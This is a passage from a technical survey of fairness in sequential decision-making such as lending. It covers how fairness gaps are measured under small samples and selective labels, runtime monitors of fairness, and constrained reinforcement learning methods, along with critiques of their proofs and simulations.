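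*What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?* (2026) argues that most audits that account for this uncertainty only report it, without specifying when a lender should change its policy, collect more data or do nothing. Under a stepwise constraint, the lender has to make that choice every month.

Equal opportunity is harder to measure because it compares true positive rates, the share of qualified people in each group who get the positive decision, so only qualified people count. If half of the 200 applicants are qualified, the margin rises to about 14 points. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) includes a hospital dataset in which the true positive rate is the share of readmitted patients whom the model flags. The rates for two racial groups rest on 43 and 31 cases. With rates near 50 percent, the margin would be about 23 points, or somewhat more because some patients appear twice. The paper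 also reports audits of identical models rerun under different numerical settings. Of the 17 pass-or-fail verdicts whose interval contained the limit of 0.05, 6 changed, while none of the other 43 did.

Small groups are also a problem for the bootstrap, a common way to get an interval by recomputing the gap on random resamples of the data. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) warns that the bootstrap is unreliable when samples are extremely small. For example, if a lender accepted all five qualified applicants from a small group, every resample would also show 100 percent acceptance, and the interval for that group's rate would have zero width.

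### Pooling past months

After two years, a lender with 200 applicants per group each month has seen 4,800 from each group. Pooling them gives the two-point margin, but only for the average gap over those two years. If the gap started at zero and grew by one point a month, it would now be 23 points, but the lender would report 11.5 points, give or take two.

The table shows the trade-off for this rate of drift, in percentage points.

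| Months pooled | Margin from sampling | Lag behind the current gap | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.8 | 0 | 9.8 |
| 5 | 4.4 | 2.0 | 6.4 |
| 12 | 2.8 | 5.5 | 8.3 |
| 24 | 2.0 | 11.5 | 13.5 |

A window of about five months is best here, but the possible error is still larger than the tolerance. *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2024) gives the general rule. If the quantity changes by at most $\eta$ per period, the best window length is proportional to $\eta^{-2/3}$ and the error to $\eta^{1/3}$. If the drift is eight times slower, the best window is four times as long, but the error is only halved.

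A lender rarely knows $\eta$, so the same work offers an algorithm that compares each window with the shorter ones inside it and treats any difference too large to be chance as a sign that the older data is out of date. *Adaptive Estimation and Learning under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2025) uses no explicit window and instead filters the noise out of the series with wavelets. It bounds the error at each point in time, which suits a stepwise constraint better than a bound on the total error. Neither method can do much about a sudden change this month, because the only evidence of it is this month's 200 applicants.

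### Why accepted applicants always show a gap of zero

More applicants would reduce sampling error, but they wouldn't solve the problem of selective labels. A lender can still measure demographic parity, but not equal opportunity, because it never learns how many qualified people it refused.

It is tempting to compute the gap from the people whose outcomes are known. Suppose each group has 100 qualified applicants, and the lender accepts 90 of them in A and 10 in B. The true gap is 80 points. Among people with known outcomes, the lender finds 90 qualified people in A and 10 in B, and it accepted every one of them, because otherwise it wouldn't know that they were qualified. In symbols, for either group,

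$$P(D=1 \mid Y=1, D=1, G) = 1$$

so the measured gap is always $1 - 1 = 0$. Valdrighi and colleagues prove this, and they show that a zero gap among accepted people is also misleading for two other criteria. One is qualification parity, which requires equal qualification rates. If 60 percent of A and 30 percent of B can repay, a lender could choose borrowers so that 90 percent of them repay in both groups. The accepted-only gap would be zero and the true one 30 points.

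Outcome data from an outside source would help. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) tests a model for equal opportunity by sampling only people known to be qualified. But if a bank drew that pool from its own past loans, the pool would leave out the qualified people the bank had always refused.

### Filling in the missing outcomes

In Valdrighi and colleagues' method, a predictor estimates the probability that each refused applicant would have repaid, and the lender randomly draws a yes or no with that probability. The lender then measures the gap using real outcomes for accepted applicants and the drawn outcomes for refused applicants.

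The method is only as good as the predictor is on refused people. Let $r_G$ be the share of group $G$ that the lender refuses, and let $\epsilon_G$ be the predictor's average error on them, which is positive if it overestimates how many are qualified. As before, $\alpha_G$ is the qualification rate and $q_G$ the true positive rate. The lender then measures a qualification rate of $\tilde\alpha_G = \alpha_G + r_G\epsilon_G$ and a true positive rate of

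$$\tilde q_G = q_G\,\frac{\alpha_G}{\tilde\alpha_G} = q_G\,(1 - b_G), \qquad b_G = \frac{r_G\,\epsilon_G}{\tilde\alpha_G}$$

Accepted people contribute no error to this formula, because their outcomes are known.

Suppose 1,000 people apply from each group, half of them are qualified, and the lender accepts half of the applicants. In both groups it accepts 300 of the 500 qualified people, so both true positive rates are 0.6 and the gap is zero. The 500 refused people in each group include 200 who are qualified. If the predictor errs by +0.1 on the refused people in A, it counts 250. If it errs by −0.1 in B, it counts 150. The lender then measures

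$$\tilde q_A = \frac{300}{550} \approx 0.545 \qquad\qquad \tilde q_B = \frac{300}{450} \approx 0.667$$

and finds a gap of 12 points that doesn't exist. The same errors can also hide a real gap. If the lender accepted 330 qualified people in A and 270 in B, the true rates would be 0.66 and 0.54, but it would measure 330/550 and 270/450, which are both 0.6. An algorithm that trains on the measured gap could settle on such a policy and appear fair.

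If the predictor erred by +0.1 in both groups, both rates in the first case would come out at 0.545, with no false gap. The damage comes from the difference between the groups' errors, and Valdrighi and colleagues' conditions limit that difference. With $v$ as the larger of $b_A$ and $b_B$, the true gap is within the tolerance $\omega$ if

$$|\tilde\Delta| \le (1-v)\frac{\omega}{2} \qquad \text{and} \qquad |b_A - b_B| \le (1-v)\frac{\omega}{2}$$

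where $\tilde\Delta$ is the measured gap. Half of the tolerance goes to the measured gap and half to the predictor's errors. For a tolerance of five points, the example allows a difference of about 0.023 between $b_A$ and $b_B$, and the actual difference is 0.20. If the errors have opposite signs, they can be no larger than about 1.2 points each. The conditions also concern expected values, so in practice sampling error comes on top.

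### Estimating errors on people the lender refused

The lender can't check these conditions directly because $\epsilon_G$ depends on the same missing outcomes. Valdrighi and colleagues estimate it from people whom the lender accepted under its current or any earlier policy, with a weight for each person:

$$w(x) = \frac{\text{share of refused applicants with features } x}{\text{share of previously accepted applicants with features } x}$$

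If 20 percent of refused applicants have a score of 600 but only 5 percent of accepted ones do, each accepted person with that score counts four times. Including earlier policies keeps the weights from becoming very large, because an applicant who has almost no chance of acceptance today may have had a good chance last year.

The estimate's error margin grows with the square root of the average squared weight and shrinks with the square root of the number of accepted people. The margin is therefore wide for a group that the lender rarely accepts, because few of its outcomes are known and its accepted members differ a good deal from those refused.

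The step from this margin to the final guarantee has a weakness, because the proof uses the bound as a limit on the size of the predictor's error when it only limits the error from above. An upper bound of +0.02 doesn't rule out an error of −0.1, like the one for B in the example. A matching lower bound would repair the argument.

The method also needs overlap, meaning every kind of applicant the lender now refuses must have had some chance of acceptance at some time. A bank that has never lent to anyone with a score below 600 can't learn about those applicants by reweighting people above it. It would have to accept some of them at random. The relation between features and repayment must also stay fixed. The method therefore covers changes in who has which score that result from the lender's decisions, but not a recession that changes how likely people with a given score are to repay. Known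 outcomes from before the recession would then be out of date. Valdrighi and colleagues suggest retraining periodically.

### The algorithm and its results

The SELLF algorithm builds on proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method that improves a policy in small steps. After each batch of decisions, SELLF retrains the predictor on the weighted outcomes of accepted people, then updates the policy with two penalties. The first applies when the measured gap exceeds half the tolerance. The second grows with the squared weights, which discourages policies that accept and refuse completely different kinds of people.

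Valdrighi and colleagues tested SELLF in a lending simulation that took starting scores for Black and white borrowers from US credit data. A repaid loan raises the borrower's score by one step out of ten, a default lowers it by one, and a refusal leaves it unchanged. The lender gains 0.2 on a repaid loan and loses 0.8 on a default. The table gives averages over ten runs with equal opportunity and a tolerance of 0.05. Profit is the final balance minus each lender's starting balance of 1,000.

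| Method | Outcomes used to measure the gap | True gap | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | None, ignores fairness | 0.38 | 625 |
| POCAR | Accepted people only | 0.37 | 627 |
| ELBERT | Accepted people only | 0.30 | 630 |
| SELLF | Real and predicted | 0.03 | 246 |
| SELLF with a cut-off | Real and predicted | 0.05 | 326 |
| POCAR with an oracle | All true outcomes | 0.05 | 157 |

POCAR is an earlier method that penalises unfair decisions, and ELBERT is Xu and colleagues' algorithm. Both kept large gaps when given only accepted people's outcomes, as expected when the measured gap is always zero. SELLF met the tolerance without seeing the missing outcomes, but it earned about 60 percent less profit than PPO. The paper's text gives SELLF's gap as 0.05 instead of 0.03. The version with a cut-off refuses everyone whose chance of acceptance is below 25 percent, and it still met the tolerance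 even though this breaks the overlap assumption.

SELLF earned more than the oracle, which had access to every true outcome. But the two use different penalties, and SELLF accepted more people, so its higher earnings don't show that missing information is an advantage. Valdrighi and colleagues trained each method only once and repeated only the deployment, so the ten runs don't measure how much the results depend on the particular training run.

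In a separate test with accuracy parity (equal error rates), the largest weight in the disadvantaged group passed 150 without a penalty on the weights. A moderate penalty brought the measured gap close to the true gap. A stronger penalty made the lender accept too many people and produced the largest true gap of all the settings.

Results on other tasks were mixed. In a school admission simulation with equal opportunity, SELLF reached a gap of 0.04, against 0.05 for the oracle and 0.27 for PPO. With qualification parity, neither SELLF nor the oracle got below 0.12, because admissions had little influence on who was qualified. In lending with accuracy parity, SELLF's gap was 0.07, worse than plain PPO's 0.04. In a bail simulation, another method achieved a gap of zero by refusing bail to everyone.

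### Monitors for a gap that moves

A lender, regulator or outside watchdog that wants to check a system without replacing its policy can use a runtime monitor, which updates an interval for the fairness measure after each decision. Unlike a shield, the monitor does not override decisions.

Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties*, explain their monitor with a coin. Nobody knows its initial probability of heads, but each toss is known to change that probability by a certain amount, for instance up one point after heads and down one point after tails. A plain average of the tosses would mix old probabilities with new ones. If $x_s$ is 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and $C_s$ is the total change before toss $s$, the monitor instead estimates the current probability as

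$$\hat p_t = C_t + \frac{(x_1 - C_1) + (x_2 - C_2) + \dots + (x_t - C_t)}{t}$$

The monitor subtracts from each toss the change that had built up by then, averages the results to estimate the initial probability, and adds the total change to get the current probability. This lets it use all the old data and avoid the trade-off between noise and lag.

In lending, the monitor tracks the difference between the two groups' average credit scores. This measures how the groups are doing, and it differs from both demographic parity and equal opportunity. If a group has $N$ members and a repayment raises the borrower's score by one point, the group's average rises by $1/N$. A default lowers it by $1/N$, and a refusal doesn't change it. The monitor requires the group sizes, the scoring rule, and complete data on scores, decisions and repayments, but not the bank's policy or people's probabilities of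 repaying. The method also assumes that applicants are a random sample of their group.

Those requirements restrict it to drift that the decisions cause and whose form is known. If a factory closes and its workers miss payments elsewhere, their scores fall without any event in the bank's records, and the interval can be wrong without warning. Henzinger and colleagues list needing information about the changes as a limitation. The intervals are also conservative. For scores from 0 to 10, their formula gives a 95 percent margin of about 0.6 points on the gap after 10,000 applicants from each group.

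In simulations of lending, the monitor's estimates followed the true gap, and each update took about 3 microseconds. A second monitor, for inspectors who divide their attention between locations, took 28 microseconds per update. Both simulations used the change rules that the monitors assumed, so they don't test how the monitors perform when those rules are wrong.

Some assumption is unavoidable. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, point out that no monitor can work for every possible kind of drift. An acceptance rate could stay at zero for any length of time and then jump to 100 percent for good, and nothing in the earlier data would reveal it. Their survey covers several sets of assumptions:

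| Assumption about drift | What a monitor can estimate |
|---|---|
| None | Only the acceptance rate so far, by counting |
| No drift | The current rate and future averages |
| Random moves between states that the monitor can see | The current rate and averages over a fixed future period |
| Random moves between hidden states, with a known limit on how slowly they mix | The long-run average only |
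| A known change after each outcome | The current rate |

A wrong assumption about drift can produce a narrow interval around the wrong value. Suppose a lender switches between accepting 90 percent and 10 percent of a group, staying at each rate for a long time, and the long-run average is 50 percent. During a long stretch at the higher rate, a monitor that assumed no drift would report a narrow interval near 90 percent.

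Cano and colleagues also distinguish between an interval that has a 95 percent chance of containing the true value at any given step and a sequence of intervals that has a 95 percent chance of containing it at every step. If a lender computes a separate 95 percent interval from each month's data for a year, the chance that at least one of the 12 misses the true value is about 46 percent. A constraint on every step needs the second, stronger guarantee, which makes the intervals wider. For a single group with a fixed acceptance rate, their formulas give a margin after 200 applicants of 9.6 percentage points if the interval only has to be right at that step, and 20.3 if the intervals have to be right at every step.

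A sequential test may be enough if an auditor only needs to know whether a gap exists. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (2023) presents tests that the auditor can update as data arrives, including when the model or the population changes.

### When one group has less data

All of these margins depend mostly on the size of the smaller group. If 350 people apply from A and 50 from B, the margin on the demographic parity gap is about 15 points, compared with 10 for two groups of 200. Unlimited data on A would reduce the 15-point margin only to 14.

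Lee, Padh and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions*, argue that this imbalance can itself cause unfair decisions. If a bank has lent to few people from a group, it is less certain about that group's applicants. A cautious bank therefore refuses them and never gets the data that would reduce its uncertainty. The gap may then persist even if the two groups are equally likely to repay.

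Lee and colleagues sort the uncertainty into six kinds according to where it enters:

- which existing inequalities the lender should correct
- how well the data represents the population
- how well the features measure what matters
- whether the model is the right one
- how reliable each individual prediction is
- what would have happened to the people it refused

This helps in choosing a remedy. More records from the same bank can narrow the interval around a prediction, but they can't determine which inequalities count as unfair or show what a particular refused applicant would have done.

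To reduce the last three kinds, a lender can deliberately accept some borderline applicants. Lee and colleagues simulated ten quarters of lending in which the bank chose these applicants at random, by their predicted chance of repayment, or from those whose prediction interval included the cut-off. The three strategies performed similarly. They also tested including estimated outcomes for refused applicants in the bank's objective, which improved fairness when the data had moderate historical or measurement bias, with little or no loss of profit. This result is hard to interpret because their definition of utility penalises refusing someone who would repay, but the training objective as printed rewards such refusals.

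The case for accepting some people at random is stronger in Valdrighi and colleagues' work, because the weights depend on it. But random acceptance has drawbacks that neither simulation fully captures. Lee and colleagues warn that two applicants with the same features could get different decisions, which may be hard to defend under discrimination law, and that customers may not accept chance as a fair procedure. A borrower accepted at random to give the bank data may also default.

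## Computing a policy that is fair at every step

A lender that can measure its gap still has to find a policy that keeps the gap small at every step and earns as much as possible in total. Deng and colleagues describe their algorithm as the first to learn such a policy when the lender doesn't know how its decisions will change people. The lender makes decisions for a while, uses the results to estimate how people change, and computes a new policy from the estimates, allowing for their likely errors.

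### Learning from one episode to the next

The method divides time into episodes of $T$ steps. This suits seasonal decisions such as mortgage applications, which peak in spring and summer. In each episode, the lender follows at least one person from each group. A person's state is their score and whether they are qualified, so five possible scores give ten states. The lender decides from the score alone but later learns whether each person was qualified, so selective labels are not a problem here.

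The lender estimates transition probabilities by counting. Suppose it has lent to 400 qualified people from group A with a score of 50, and at the next step 100 of them were qualified and had a score of 75. It estimates the probability of that transition as 25 percent. It pools counts from all steps and all earlier episodes, which is valid only if the transition probabilities never change.

Counting alone can mislead a lender. If its first few borrowers with low scores happen to default, it may stop lending to such people and never discover that they were unlucky. Deng and colleagues therefore add an exploration bonus to the estimated reward for each combination of state and decision:

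$$b = \min\left\{2T,\ \ 2T\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(16\,S M T k^2/\delta)}{N}}\right\}$$

Here $S$ is the number of states, $M$ the number of possible decisions, $k$ the current episode, $\delta$ the accepted probability of failure, and $N$ the number of times the lender has seen the combination. With 10 states, 2 decisions, 8 steps and 95 percent confidence, a combination seen 100 times has a bonus of about 11 in episode 1,000. That is more than the lender could earn in the whole episode, which is at most 8 because each decision's reward lies between 0 and 1. The bonus falls to 1 after about 12,600 observations. Bonuses this large push the lender towards the combinations it has seen least. They also make it very unlikely that the lender underestimates what the best fair policy would earn.

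In episode $k$, the lender must also accept applicants at every score, including those it considers worst, with a probability of at least $k^{-1/3}$. This minimum is 50 percent in episode 8, 10 percent in episode 1,000 and 1 percent in episode 1,000,000.

The proof is flawed here because it needs enough observations of refusals as well as acceptances, but the rule as written sets a minimum only for acceptances. A lender could accept everyone with the top score and never learn how a refusal affects them. Adding a matching minimum for refusals would repair the proof from episode 8 onwards. Before then, the two minimums add up to more than 100 percent, so no policy can meet both.

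### Occupancy measures

Once the lender has its estimates, it has to find the best policy for them. If the unknowns are the acceptance probabilities, the problem gets complicated quickly, because who applies at step 5 depends on the acceptance probabilities at steps 1 to 4 multiplied together. An occupancy measure avoids these long products by treating the probability of each situation as the unknown. Let $\mu_t^G(x,y,d)$ be the probability that a person from group $G$ has score $x$, qualification $y$ and decision $d$ at step $t$. The demographic parity gap is then a difference between two sums:

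$$\Delta_t = \sum_{x,y}\mu_t^A(x,y,1) - \sum_{x,y}\mu_t^B(x,y,1)$$

The expected reward is also a weighted sum of the unknowns. A further set of equations makes each step follow from the one before, so that the share of a group in state $(x',y')$ equals the share that moves there:

$$\sum_{d}\mu_{t+1}^G(x',y',d) = \sum_{x,y,d}\mu_t^G(x,y,d)\,P^G(x',y'\mid x,y,d)$$

The objective and constraints are all linear, so if the lender could see who was qualified, it could solve the demographic parity problem as a linear program, as Wen and colleagues do for equal long-run returns.

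But the lender can't see who is qualified, and nothing so far stops the program from accepting every qualified person with a score of 50 and refusing every unqualified person with the same score. At each score, the acceptance rate has to be the same for both:

$$\frac{\mu_t(x,1,1)}{\mu_t(x,1,1)+\mu_t(x,1,0)} = \frac{\mu_t(x,0,1)}{\mu_t(x,0,1)+\mu_t(x,0,0)}$$

Multiplying out and cancelling gives

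$$\mu_t(x,1,1)\,\mu_t(x,0,0) = \mu_t(x,0,1)\,\mu_t(x,1,0)$$

Each side is a product of two unknowns, which makes the problem quadratic. With five scores, eight steps and two groups, there are 80 of these equations and 320 unknowns. *Solving infinite-horizon POMDPs with memoryless stochastic policies in state-action space* (Müller and Montúfar, 2022) derives the same kind of equation for partially observed processes (POMDPs) that never end. So for demographic parity, the difficulty comes from the hidden qualification, not the fairness constraint. Equal opportunity adds more products, because comparing two true positive rates means multiplying sums from one group by sums from the other.

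The products matter because the average of two valid solutions may not be valid. For example, suppose 80 people have the same score at step 5. Under one policy, earlier loans have left 60 of them qualified, and the lender accepts all 80. Under another, only 20 are qualified, and the lender refuses all 80. Both policies treat qualified and unqualified people alike. Averaging the two gives 30 qualified and 10 unqualified people accepted, and 10 qualified and 30 unqualified people refused. The acceptance rate is then 75 percent for qualified people and 25 percent for unqualified ones, which a lender that sees only the score cannot achieve. In a linear program, every average of valid solutions is valid, so a solver can keep improving its solution until it reaches the best one. With the products, it can stop at a solution that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall.

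*The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs* (2021) notes that finding the best policy that depends only on the current observation is NP-hard in general, so no method can solve every case efficiently unless a huge class of problems that researchers believe have no efficient solution turn out to have one. Some cases may still be manageable. Müller and Montúfar solved mazes with up to 199 positions in which the agent could see only the eight neighbouring cells. Their method found policies with about as much reward as two alternatives did, and took less time, but the mazes had no fairness constraints.

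Deng and colleagues used Gurobi, a commercial solver, with a limit of five minutes per problem. Their theorems assume the lender finds the best solution each time, so they don't cover a policy that Gurobi returns because it ran out of time.

### How far the constraint is relaxed

Requiring a gap of exactly zero under the estimated transitions would be a mistake. The best fair policy has no gap under the true transitions, but it will usually appear to have one under the estimates, and an exact constraint would rule it out. Deng and colleagues therefore allow an estimated gap of up to $c_k$, which shrinks as data accumulate. With their suggested settings, the formula for demographic parity in their Lemma 4.2 becomes

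$$c_k = T\sqrt{2S\,\ln\frac{16\,S^2 M T^2 k^3}{\delta}}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{N_A}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{N_B}}\right)+\frac{2}{k}$$

where $N_A$ and $N_B$ are the numbers of times the lender has seen the rarest combination of state and decision in each group.

At episode 1,000, with 10 states, 2 decisions, 8 steps and 95 percent confidence, the logarithm is about 35.9. The square root is then about 26.8, and multiplying it by 8 gives about 214.5. If both groups have the same count $N$, the relaxation is about $429/\sqrt{N} + 0.002$.

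| Observations of the rarest combination in each group | Largest estimated gap allowed |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 13.6 |
| 10,000 | 4.3 |
| 185,000 | 1.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.43 |
| 80,000,000 | 0.05 |

A gap between two probabilities can't exceed 1, so the constraint has no effect until the lender has seen the rarest combination in each group about 185,000 times. Even if observations were spread evenly over all 20 combinations, this would take 3.7 million decisions per group, or more than 460 people from each group in every earlier episode. Before then, the algorithm maximises reward plus bonuses, and only the minimum acceptance probability limits the gap.

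The end of the lemma's proof has a 2 in place of the first $T$, which would lower the figure to about 11,000. But the proof adds up errors over $T$ steps, so the formula in the lemma is correct.

The relaxation applies to the estimated gap, and the true gap can exceed the estimated one by about the same amount. The guarantee on the true gap is therefore uninformative until about 740,000 observations. Equal opportunity requires even more observations because its formula has a larger numerator and divides by roughly the square of the lowest estimated probability that a person will be qualified at the next step. If that probability is 50 percent in both groups, the relaxation stays above 1 until about 27 million observations.

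These numbers are large more because the formula is conservative than because the lender knows little. After 10,000 observations of a combination, the margin of error on any one transition probability is at most about one percentage point, but the formula allows a gap of 4.3. A lender could probably do well with a much smaller relaxation, but would lose the guarantee.

### What the theorems guarantee

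Deng and colleagues prove that, with high probability and after a threshold number of episodes, the average gap per step in episode $k$ is at most of order

$$k^{-1/3}\sqrt{S\,T\,\ln(S^2 T M k^3/\delta)}$$

The average reward per step is lower than the best fair policy's by a similar amount multiplied by $T$. The proof bounds the gap at each step separately, so small gaps at some steps can't offset a large gap at another.

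The exponent comes from the minimum acceptance probability. The count for the rarest combination grows in proportion to the number of episodes times that minimum, which is $k \times k^{-1/3} = k^{2/3}$. Estimation errors are inversely proportional to the square root of the count, so they shrink as $k^{-1/3}$. Ignoring the logarithm, the lender needs eight times as many episodes to halve the bound and a thousand times as many to cut it to a tenth.

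Several assumptions restrict the result:

- **Every transition must be possible.** Whatever the decision, a person in any state must have at least some fixed positive probability of reaching any other state by the next step. Someone with the lowest score who can't repay must have a chance of having the top score and being able to repay one step later. The assumption fails in Valdrighi and colleagues' lending simulation, where scores move by at most one level at a time.
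- **The best fair policy must be uncertain at every score.** It has to accept and refuse people at each score with at least some positive probability. This excludes an ordinary cut-off, under which the lender accepts everyone above a certain score and refuses everyone below it.
- **The transition probabilities must never change.** The guarantee therefore covers decision-driven drift but not outside drift.
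- **Episodes must be independent.** Each one begins from the same starting state, so loans in one episode can't affect who applies in the next. The drift that the method handles lasts for one episode, or eight steps in the experiments.

The problem always has a solution under these assumptions, because a lender that accepts everyone satisfies both demographic parity and equal opportunity at every step. However, accepting everyone may be financially ruinous for the lender.

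### The FICO experiment

Deng and colleagues tested the algorithm in a lending simulation built from the credit scores of non-Hispanic White and Black Americans. The score distributions and the repayment rate at each score come from FICO, the company behind the most widely used US credit score. The simulation has five scores (0, 25, 50, 75 and 100) and eight steps per episode. The lender updated its policy 16 times, after 8 episodes, then 16, doubling up to 262,144. After each update, the researchers evaluated the new policy on 8,000 episodes, and they ran the whole experiment five times.

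The simulation uses invented rules for how scores change. For example, a person with a score of 50 who gets a loan has a 41 percent chance of a higher score at the next step, whether or not they are qualified. For a qualified person with the same score who is refused, the chance is 32 percent. Except at the top score, a loan improves the prospects of someone who can't repay exactly as much as those of someone who can. The simulation therefore can't show what happens when loans harm borrowers, and studying that harm is one of the main reasons to model how decisions change a population.

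The simulation is also easier than the general problem. After each step, it draws a person's new qualification from the repayment rate for their group and new score, regardless of whether they were qualified before. This fixes the share of qualified people at each score, which makes the quadratic equations linear under the true transitions. The algorithm isn't given this information and still solves the quadratic version, but the experiment doesn't test how well it handles a hidden qualification that persists.

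The rewards limit the results even more. They depend on the group:

| | Repaid loan | Default |
|---|---|---|
| One group | gains 0.1 × score | loses 0.9 × score |
| The other group | gains 0.9 × score | loses 0.1 × score |

On average, a loan to someone with a 50 percent chance of repaying loses 0.4 times their credit score in one group and gains 0.4 times their score in the other. A lender that ignores fairness and future effects would approve people in the first group only if their chance of repaying is above 90 percent, but people in the second if it is above 10 percent. Most of the unfairness that the algorithm must remove could therefore come from the rewards rather than from differences in credit scores. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that such a decision-maker may be irrational and unfair. Rewards also scale with the score, so a loan to someone with a score of 0 loses nothing even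 if they default. The lender can use these approvals to close part of a demographic parity gap, which makes fairness appear to reduce its reward less than it would reduce a bank's.

Deng and colleagues compared their algorithm with two kinds of competitor. One maximised reward without a fairness constraint, and the other subtracted a penalty for the squared gap, with penalty weights of 1, 10 and 1,000. The results appear only as plots. They report that their method's violation settled at a stable level and that its results varied less between runs. In the 2022 preprint, they also reported that it beat the competitors on the Pareto frontier, meaning a smaller gap at any given reward, but they dropped that claim from the version published in 2023. Three penalty weights are in any case too few to trace the best trade-offs a penalty could achieve.

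It is also unclear whether the fairness constraint had any effect for much of the experiment, because Deng and colleagues don't state how many people took part in each episode. With one person per group, the lender would have seen each combination about 105,000 times on average by episode 262,144. At 95 percent confidence, the relaxation for demographic parity would still have been at least 1.6, which is larger than any possible gap. With ten people per group, it would have been at least 0.5, which allows a gap of 50 percentage points.

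A second experiment used artificial data in which scores change the same way for qualified and unqualified people. A score then has no direct connection to the ability to repay, so this experiment resembles lending even less than the first.

### Penalties with a fixed weight

A penalty is easier to use than a constraint because it only changes the reward, so standard reinforcement learning methods still work. *Policy Optimization with Advantage Regularization for Long-Term Fairness in Decision Systems* (2022) adds a penalty to proximal policy optimization. The penalty applies to the advantage, which is how much better a decision is than the policy's average decision in the same situation. This lowers the advantage of unfair decisions during training, even if they are profitable.

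The penalty can target different kinds of unfairness. *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies* (2025) compares its method with two that penalise the advantage, one aimed at equal opportunity and the other at making the two groups' features more alike. Unlike the FICO experiment, its lending simulation includes changes in qualification that are unrelated to the lender's decisions.

A penalty doesn't set a limit on the gap, however. Suppose that a gap of $\Delta$ earns the lender an extra $v\Delta$ and costs it a penalty of $\lambda\Delta^2$. The most profitable gap is

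$$\Delta = \frac{v}{2\lambda}$$

If $v = 1$, the penalty weights in the FICO experiment would give gaps of 50 points, 5 points and 0.05 points. A lender with a tolerance of 5 points could choose $\lambda = 10$, but it would have to know $v$ first. If unfairness became three times as profitable at a later step, the same weight would produce a gap of 15 points. To enforce a stepwise constraint, the penalty would need a different weight at each step, and the right weights would change whenever the population did.

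### Primal-dual training

Primal-dual methods find the weights automatically. They start from the Lagrangian, which adds each constraint to the reward with its own multiplier. For stepwise fairness, it could be

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} R_t\right] + \sum_{t=1}^{T}\lambda_t\,(\omega - |\Delta_t|)$$

The method alternates between improving the policy for the current multipliers and adjusting the multipliers for the current policy. For example, $\lambda_3$ increases when the gap at step 3 exceeds the tolerance $\omega$ and decreases, though never below zero, when the gap is below the tolerance.

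The policy may never settle. A large gap raises the multiplier until the policy overcorrects. The multiplier then falls, and the gap returns. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) show in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* that a standard primal-dual method oscillates in this way on a problem with only two possible actions. They point out that the usual guarantees apply to a mixture of the policies from training, which requires storing every policy and picking one at random.

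A mixture of policies is poorly suited to a constraint that must hold at every step. Suppose half of the stored policies accept 60 percent of A and 40 percent of B, and the other half do the reverse. The mixture has no gap on average, but a lender that draws one policy for the month has a 20-point gap that month, much like Oak Bank. Drawing a new policy for each applicant would avoid this, but the lender would have to keep thousands of old policies in use and explain them to a regulator.

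Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) observe in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* that the usual regret bounds allow the same kind of cancellation, with slack in one round offsetting a violation in another. They give the first primal-dual method whose cumulative violation, which does not allow such offsets, grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

Lu and colleagues proved faster convergence for the final policy itself. Their method rewards the policy for keeping some randomness in its decisions, so that each set of multipliers has a single best policy and the solution doesn't jump between equally good ones. It also pulls the multipliers slightly towards zero at each update, which damps the oscillation. The number of policy updates needed for an error of $\epsilon$ grows like $\epsilon^{-3.5}$, so halving the error takes about 11 times as many updates. For the final policy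 in Müller and colleagues' method, the number grows like $\epsilon^{-10}$, so halving the error takes about 1,000 times as many. Lu and colleagues also don't assume that every state is reachable, a clear advantage over the theorems for stepwise fairness.

But these results concern limits on expected totals when the decision-maker sees the full state. Demographic parity at each step could fit this form if the state included the group and the step number, with two constraints per step to limit the gap in either direction. A hidden qualification, which makes the lender's problem quadratic, would not fit.

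### Starting strict instead of lenient

Under the relaxation $c_k$, the lender may use a policy unless the data show that it is unfair. When Satija and colleagues limit the difference in returns, they instead require the data to show that a policy is fair, as does *Group Fairness in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*. The learner computes an optimistic return for one group and a pessimistic return for the other, then does the same with the groups reversed. It may use a policy only if both differences are within the tolerance. Early on, few or no policies pass this test, so the learner keeps using its fair starting policy.

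This caution increases the regret bound. In the multi-task version, the main part of the bound is inversely proportional to the difference between the tolerance and the starting policy's gap. If the tolerance is 5 and the starting gap is 4, that part is five times as large as it would be with a starting gap of zero.

Neither work applies the technique to a constraint at every step, though it seems well suited to one. The main obstacle is usually finding a starting policy, and here one is always available. A lender that accepts 30 percent of applicants at random from each group satisfies demographic parity and equal opportunity at every step, however the population changes. It would lose money while it gathered data, perhaps for a long time, because these methods also use wide safety margins. But the lender would bear the burden of learning, which falls on the applicants under a relaxation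 that forbids nothing.

### Many overlapping groups

A policy can be fair to women and fair to Black applicants but unfair to Black women. Ten yes-or-no characteristics produce 1,024 intersections. Deng and colleagues extend their method to several groups by comparing every pair, which would require about 524,000 comparisons at each step. The lender would also need 185,000 observations of the rarest combination in every intersection, even those with only a few members.

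*Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces* (Eaton, Hussing and colleagues, 2025) sets up a game between a learner, which tries to get a high total reward, and a regulator, which looks for the group that is doing worst. In each round, the regulator puts extra weight on that group's rewards, and the learner finds the best policy for the new weights. The groups don't have to be listed, because the regulator needs only a way to search for the worst-off one. When there are few enough states to list, the number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the number of groups, so going from 1,000 groups to 1,000,000 roughly doubles that part of the requirement. The bound grows much faster with the number of states, as the sixth power.

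The method requires each group's expected reward over the whole episode to reach a minimum, rather than requiring parity. The highest achievable minimum is called the minimax solution. Eaton and colleagues argue that this is better for every group than equal rewards. If some policy gives every group a reward of 5, the minimax solution gives the worst-off group at least 5, so no group does worse and some may do better. This avoids the objection that equality can come from harming the better-off group. But the method only constrains total rewards, so it would allow a pattern like Oak Bank's.

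Its guarantee also applies to a mixture of policies, any one of which could treat some group badly. Eaton and colleagues suggest counting only shortfalls, so that a policy that gives a group more than required can't offset one that gives it less.

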